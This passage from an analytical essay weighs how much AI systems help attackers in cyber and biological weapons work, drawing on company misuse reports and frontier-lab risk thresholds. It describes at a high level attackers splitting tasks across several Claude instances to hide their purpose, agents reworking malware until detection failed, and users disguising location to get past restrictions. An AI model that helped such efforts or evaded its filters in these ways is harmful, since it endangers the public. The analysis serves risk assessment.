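| Chinese-speaking group that included two computing undergraduates | Some training, and one student had interned at a security company | Searched security products for unknown flaws, wrote and tested exploits | Built the automated routines and took part in live intrusions | Student data from an education company, and citizens' addresses from a Southeast Asian agency |
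| A lone French-speaking political activist | Not stated | Helped write an exploit, examined targets, helped build a search engine for stolen data | Chose the targets and published the data | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets, and a site exposing people linked to a political movement |

Anthropic's own cases only partly support its conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The Russian group and the ShinyHunters affiliates were probably already capable of serious attacks, and they gained mostly speed and volume. For example, one affiliate used AI agents to take login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

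The students are more relevant to the reply, because they had some training but were not yet established experts. One of the group's automated routines produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. These may not all be real, although the group confirmed in its own laboratory several unknown flaws in a security product. A computing student with a security internship can sometimes find such flaws unaided, but probably not at that rate.

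The activist is the best example of one person doing what used to take a team. The activist got into a third of the targets, and used a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress against at least four of them. Anthropic doesn't say what this person could do before using Claude. How well the case supports the fourth premise depends heavily on whether the activist had years of programming experience or none.

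The Russian group had automated some of its adaptation. When a security product detected its malware, AI agents altered and retested the program until it went undetected. Under the third premise, this kind of response is the human's job. However, the agents had a clear test to pass and could retry as often as needed, so their success doesn't show that they could handle unexpected problems without those advantages.

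A Russian-speaking criminal in the same report had less success trying to reach an unreleased version of Claude. The criminal stole AI access keys from a company that supplies AI services, attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, and tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, all of which failed, according to Anthropic.

### A rocket that failed its test

The same report describes a group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets and missiles and already had the hardware and some relevant expertise. The group used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write the programs that steer a rocket and keep it stable. Its members gave several copies of Claude different roles, such as writing or reviewing code, and split up the work to hide its purpose. Anthropic's filters blocked many of their requests but not all.

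The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, members asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they produced a working weapon.

These people resemble the trained person from an adjacent field, and they evidently thought Claude could supply what they didn't know. Their gain remains unproven after one failed test, but the failure doesn't show that they were wrong, since rockets built by experienced engineers also fail. Before Anthropic banned them, they had also built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude, so they kept some of what they had gained.

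### Biologists who hid where they were

Anthropic also published five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. It describes everyone involved as a working scientist and does not claim that any of them intended harm. But the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* states that the researchers used the models "to develop biological weapons", which goes well beyond what Anthropic claims.

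Anthropic's filters dealt with the five cases very differently:

- They blocked a request for help with a grant application to make chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, more transmissible. The platform that carried the request later sent such questions to other companies' models, and Claude did help edit the project's later documents.
- They kept a bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models for several weeks. Anthropic judges that the help was mainly clerical.
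- They allowed Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The project planned to weaken a virus, and the draft took about an hour.
- They let two projects on toxins go ahead largely unimpeded. Both had mainly medical aims, but one researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports.

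Anthropic says the last result was intended, because the filters exist mainly to keep novices away from known weapons. All five users had disguised their location or used intermediaries to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. This shows they were willing to break the rules to use the models, but a scientist with harmless aims in an excluded country has the same reason to do so.

In these cases Claude mostly saved time for people who already had the expertise. After a grant application is written, most of the work of the experiment remains. Anthropic does not consider the cases evidence that Claude is making biological threats imminent. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

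None of the five cases involves a completed attack. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological weapons project or released a pathogen. This doesn't rule out a human attacker who got advice from a chatbot. Investigators could link such an attack to AI help only if they found the conversations.

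### Why the record is hard to interpret

AI companies can see only what people do on their own services. Anthropic could see the chikungunya platform's requests to Claude, but not the answers from other companies' models. Someone who downloads a model and runs it privately may never appear in any company's report.

The published cases are also an unusual selection. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, and says they are not typical misuse. AWS learned much more about the attacker it described than it would have about a careful one, because the person had left attack plans and victims' data unencrypted on a public server.

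The way cases are detected and published can easily make one type of attacker look dominant. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 novices and 100 experts misuse a model, and its developer catches 60 of the novices and 20 of the experts. Novices would appear to outnumber experts three to one. If the developer then published only its most impressive cases, readers might conclude that nearly all attackers were experts.

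Anthropic (2026) analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that the most common use was making attack tools such as malware, at 67.3% of the accounts. That is about 560 accounts, though not 560 people, because one operation may use many accounts. The figure measures what people asked for, not whether the tools worked or whether the same people could have bought or written them without AI.

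The most serious problem is that incident reports have no baseline, like the bicycle trial with only the chatbot group. Anthropic defines uplift as the extra harm that AI made possible, and judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it can't observe the same attackers working without AI. Klein's estimate of ten people is an informed guess about labour, and it doesn't show whether GTG-1002 would have found those ten people and carried out the campaign without AI.

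Anthropic also has its own interests. The Stack quotes Yann LeCun's accusation that the company was "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. WDBO (2026) reports that the September 2026 account appeared while Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public. These interests are a reason to treat its broader conclusions with caution, but they don't show that the incidents are false. Anthropic also admits that its own filters failed many times, which is unlikely to help its reputation. One part of the Russian case has outside support, since Microsoft had already described the same hotel Wi-Fi attack method.

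### Was expertise what the attackers lacked?

Many of the best-documented attackers already had the expertise, so they don't fit the fourth premise. GTG-1002, the Russian espionage group and the ShinyHunters affiliates used AI mainly to do more work with fewer people. This uplift in volume would happen even if a lack of expertise had never held anyone back.

The AWS attacker fits the premise better, as does a criminal in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) who had only basic coding skills and sold AI-generated ransomware. Both used AI to produce software they probably could not have written themselves. The Yemeni group may also fit, if a shortage of software engineers was holding it back. So the premise probably holds for some cyber attackers. Their gains seem to have been largest where victims' defences were weak, and AWS's account suggests that the gains shrank quickly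 where defences were good.

The record doesn't show whether the premise holds for biology. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who thought AI's main threat was that it lowers the barrier for less skilled actors and states. None of Anthropic's five cases involves an unskilled person. But Anthropic chose to describe sophisticated users whose aims were hard to judge, reasoning that openly malicious requests tend to come from less capable people. The absence of novices from its report is therefore no evidence that novices aren't trying or that they would fail.

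Better evidence would come from an attacker who had tried without AI, failed for lack of knowledge, and then succeeded at the same thing with AI. Neither Anthropic nor AWS documents such a case among the attackers described here. Police and intelligence agencies are more likely to find one, because they can seize an attacker's computer and read both the failed attempts and the conversations with the model.

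## Where does an inability to learn quickly still limit the harm?

None of the attacks that Anthropic and AWS described came close to a catastrophe. A sceptic who judges intelligence by how efficiently a system learns can argue that this is because an assistant that learns poorly can do only limited damage, even though it makes some people more dangerous. The worst weapons may have to be new ones, long projects run into faults that nobody has written about, and defenders change what they do.

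### Known weapons and new ones

AI developers already distinguish known weapons from novel ones when deciding which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company elsewhere calls CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the AI makes possible |
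|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining, and using, a known weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Developing and using a new weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19, without recruiting one of a few hundred top specialists |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known threat |
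| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | An expert develops a new threat, or the AI makes a regulated or new one by itself with laboratory equipment |

A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help "that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". One way to reach Critical is to "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". In both companies' schemes, the user and the weapon change together from one level to the next. Neither scheme has a separate level for a trained team working on a known weapon, the case where the reply to the sceptic looks strongest.

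Both companies also compare new models with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This prevents a large total improvement from going unnoticed because it happened in small steps.

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 (*System Card*, 2026). The model shared several weaknesses with the earlier Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic thought these limited its ability to replace scarce experts. This roughly fits the reply, in which a model has stored methods for known weapons but too little judgement to invent new ones. But the CB-1 label is Anthropic's own assessment, and no published wet-lab trial has tested it.

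A model that falls short of CB-2 may still help with new weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the threshold used to require the ability to assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In May 2026 Anthropic changed this to the ability to replace world-leading specialists, and called the change a clarification. The new wording looks harder to satisfy, because a model could save an expert-backed team months of work without replacing a leading specialist. Two weeks later, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but thought that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

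An exercise with Mythos 5.2, released in November, better shows what the model lacks. The blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants used the model for 16 hours on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it, a speedup of about 7.5 times at eight hours a day. Yet no report to date has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers with little real relevance and exaggerating how new a small variation was.

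These results suggest that a model can be very good at assisting research and still be poor at inventing. However, they come from only 16 participants per scenario. Although thezvi agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, he asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. In an outside review of the same decision about Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR also notes how much the decision depends on evaluations that people have to run.

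### Why cyber reached the higher level sooner

OpenAI thinks its models have already crossed the equivalent line in cyber. A model is rated High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", which is mainly a matter of volume. The Critical rating requires something closer to novelty. A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

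In October, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model with the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as Astra but looser limits on what it may answer. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Critical in cyber but only High in biology and chemistry. So one system can be good enough to find new attacks in one field but not in another. One likely reason is that biological results take much longer to check.

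Anthropic, by contrast, saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities, and thezvi reports a similar judgement about Mythos 5.2. Yet Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 tasks on ExploitGym (39%), close to Astra's 42.4%. The companies seem to disagree partly about what counts as new. Anthropic's higher level requires "novel offensive capability development and adaptive persistence", which may not include finding a familiar kind of mistake in unfamiliar code. OpenAI's definition includes such a discovery if the model can repeat it across enough well-protected systems.

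### Does a catastrophe need a new weapon?

An attacker doesn't need a new biological agent to cause catastrophic harm. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. OpenAI judges whether a new agent is dangerous by comparing it with Class A, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's top category of bioterrorism agents, which already includes smallpox and anthrax.

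A new agent would be more dangerous than a known one mainly because no defence would be ready for it. OpenAI warns that a new agent as severe as those in Class A could cause millions of deaths "with few available societal safeguards". By contrast, governments hold smallpox vaccine and know how to use it, and officially only two laboratories in the world still keep the virus. Known agents therefore satisfy the first premise, that people can do serious harm by known methods, but their history overstates what an attacker could achieve with them now. The sceptic can reasonably object that invention makes a difference, but not that catastrophe requires it.

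Invention also doesn't always require general fluid intelligence. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) used AI models trained on DNA sequences, much as LLMs are trained on text, to write complete genomes for new bacteriophages. The researchers made and tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses can't infect people, and the models' developers had left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of the training data.

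A genome model can't work out the rules of an unfamiliar game or explain what it has done. In Chollet's terms, it is a narrow skill program. It generated new sequences from patterns it had learned in existing ones, and laboratory tests identified the 5% that worked. The novelty therefore came from stored skill and extensive testing, much as a model can find a new software flaw by checking for familiar mistakes.

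The experiment is much weaker evidence that somebody could design a human pandemic. The researchers were experts, and they started from one of the smallest and best-studied viruses in biology. They could also test in the laboratory whether a phage killed bacteria. No comparable test would show how a virus would spread through a human population, which is the step that Montague considers by far the hardest. Design models may supply some of the ideas for a new weapon, but they don't provide evidence that it would work.

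Anthropic has begun testing general models on related skills. MCNAIR reports that its newest automated test for CB-2, introduced in May 2026, requires the model to design RNA sequences.

### Failures that no manual describes

Even a project based on known methods can go wrong in a way that no manual mentions. The user can then examine the sample, remember what she did differently and try something else, even if, as sceptics argue, an assistant with only stored methods has little to offer at that point.

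Someone who has never seen a procedure work may not be able to tell an AI's good suggestions from its bad ones. Many novices in Active Site's trial followed designs that could not have worked, and novices in Zhang and colleagues' study were often wrong even when they felt sure.

A novice who can't judge advice can lose a lot of time. Suppose an assistant suggests five explanations for a fault, only one of which is right, and each takes a week to test. A trained user can rule out three of the wrong ones without testing them, so she finds the right one in 1.5 weeks on average. A novice who tests the five in random order until she finds the right one needs three weeks on average. Over ten such faults, the novice would spend an average of 15 weeks more than the trained user.

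If all five explanations are wrong, the trained user finds out in two weeks because she only has to test the two she couldn't dismiss. The novice has to test all five, which takes five weeks. All five are more likely to be wrong when nobody has recorded the fault before.

Fifteen weeks is about three and a half months, and 30 weeks is about seven. Righetti expects most lone attackers to give up within a few months, so if an assistant can't diagnose new faults, the delay might be enough to make most novices quit. This limitation would be much less of an obstacle for a trained person, or for a group with the money and patience to wait.

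Anthropic reached a compatible judgement about Claude Sonnet 5, one of its less capable 2026 models. It thought the model would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, but was unsure how much it might speed up people with expertise. This is a company's assessment rather than a trial, and stronger models may help novices more.

The choice of project also affects how many faults are unrecorded. When thousands of people have carried out a procedure, somebody has probably described most of what goes wrong, but no such records exist for a weapon that hasn't been made yet. The sceptic's first two points are therefore stronger together than separately, because a project that needs invention also needs more diagnosis, with fewer records to consult.

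Turning a laboratory result into a weapon may be largely unfamiliar work even when the agent is known. The designers of the Soviet anthrax weapon had all the relevant expertise but still needed years to adapt production to another plant. A small group might attempt something far less ambitious, which would require less adaptation but probably also do less harm.

### When defenders catch up

A fixed set of skills loses value as opponents learn to counter it, which happened to OpenAI's Dota program. An AI system that knows only old ways into a network becomes less useful as defenders close them.

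In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says each round of work on the Firefox browser with a new Claude model has left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". If Anthropic had stopped at one model, that model would presumably have become less and less useful against Firefox. But Grinstead also says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results on measures of vulnerability discovery. According to Anthropic, an unnamed security company found that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found.

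Individual models may learn nothing after training, but their developers keep replacing them. Anthropic released versions of Mythos in April, June, September and November 2026. An attacker who can switch to each new model benefits from what the developer has learned without having to learn anything herself. An attacker who depends on a stolen or downloaded model would have to wait until she could steal or download a newer one.

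New models also help defenders, and developers can give defenders earlier access. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic first gave Mythos only to certain government agencies, financial institutions and major software companies, to reduce the risk of hacks. But similar abilities can become cheap within weeks. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra had reached the Critical level by late October, less than two months after OpenAI had put Astra at that level. OpenAI released Terra to paying ChatGPT users generally, with the protections it had built for Astra. Those protections now limit what a malicious subscriber can do with Terra more than price or scarcity does.

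Finding a flaw first doesn't help if nobody installs the fix, and Verizon's data showed how slow organisations are to do so. The most expensive cyber attack on record also relied partly on an old flaw. In June 2017, the Russian military released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world and caused damage that US officials put at about $10 billion. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw more than three months earlier. (NotPetya also spread by stealing passwords, so it could reach some machines that did have the fix.)

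Many attempts can also make up for poor methods, as they did for AWS's low-skilled attacker. If an old method works against only one organisation in 1,000, an attacker who tries it on 5,000 can expect about five successes and has a 99.3% chance of at least one. The calculation assumes that the targets' defences are independent. If one software company automatically fixes the flaw on all the targets' machines, all 5,000 attempts fail. Finding five other vulnerable organisations also doesn't help the attacker if she needs to reach one particular power station.

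Biological defences change much more slowly than cyber defences. A software company can sometimes write a fix in a day and send it to millions of machines overnight. Chinese researchers published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine 11 months later, in December. That was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, and making and distributing enough doses for the world took much longer.

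Defenders already have vaccines or drugs for many known agents, but these protect people only once health services have delivered them, whereas software can update automatically. Knowledge about a pathogen can therefore stay useful to an attacker for decades. The sceptic's point that defenders adapt is weaker in biology than in computing, although governments and companies can still adapt earlier in the process, for instance by tightening checks on who buys dangerous materials.

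A biological attacker also lacks the main advantage of a cyberattacker, who can make thousands of attempts in an afternoon. Each biological attempt takes months, and failed attempts give the police more chances to notice. However, an attack with a contagious agent might need to succeed only once.

### How much harm is within reach?

How much fluid intelligence an attacker needs depends heavily on the scale of harm in question, and "catastrophic" covers a very wide range. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems.

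**Serious harm** here means anything below OpenAI's line, such as a ransomware attack on a hospital or a poisoning that kills dozens of people. The reply works well at this level because known methods are enough, the projects can be short, and a cyber attacker can abandon any well-defended victim. The case is less certain for physical weapons, where the evidence of uplift comes mostly from written plans.

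A known biological agent could cause mass-casualty harm, meaning thousands to millions of deaths, even if the worst weapons would have to be new. The more important limits are unrecorded faults and the time it takes to overcome them, which should stop far more novices than trained people. It is therefore plausible that stored expertise is enough for AI to help a small, capable team with gaps in its knowledge. This remains largely untested, because trials so far have mostly studied novices and have measured only parts of the work.

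Cyber attacks look less likely to cause harm on this scale. NotPetya did far less damage than the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition, even though a state was behind it. An attack that disabled power or water for weeks could be much worse, but it would have to keep working while engineers tried to restore the system. The attacker's ability to adapt would then matter again, and she couldn't switch to an easier victim.

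**Civilisation-threatening harm** would have to exceed anything in modern history. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, nearly 3% of the world's population, and COVID-19 killed at least seven million, but governments, farms and hospitals continued to function through both. To do permanent damage to civilisation, an attacker would probably need either an agent much worse than these viruses or a campaign that kept succeeding while the whole world responded to it.

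Either would require a great deal of invention or adaptation, and an assistant that learns poorly could supply little of it. The sceptic's case is strongest here. A large state programme could have its own scientists do that part of the work, but it is also the least likely to be held back by a lack of expertise. The fourth premise, that missing expertise is the obstacle, is therefore weakest for such programmes. They might still gain speed, or the expertise of a rare specialist they could not recruit, which is the danger CB-2 describes.
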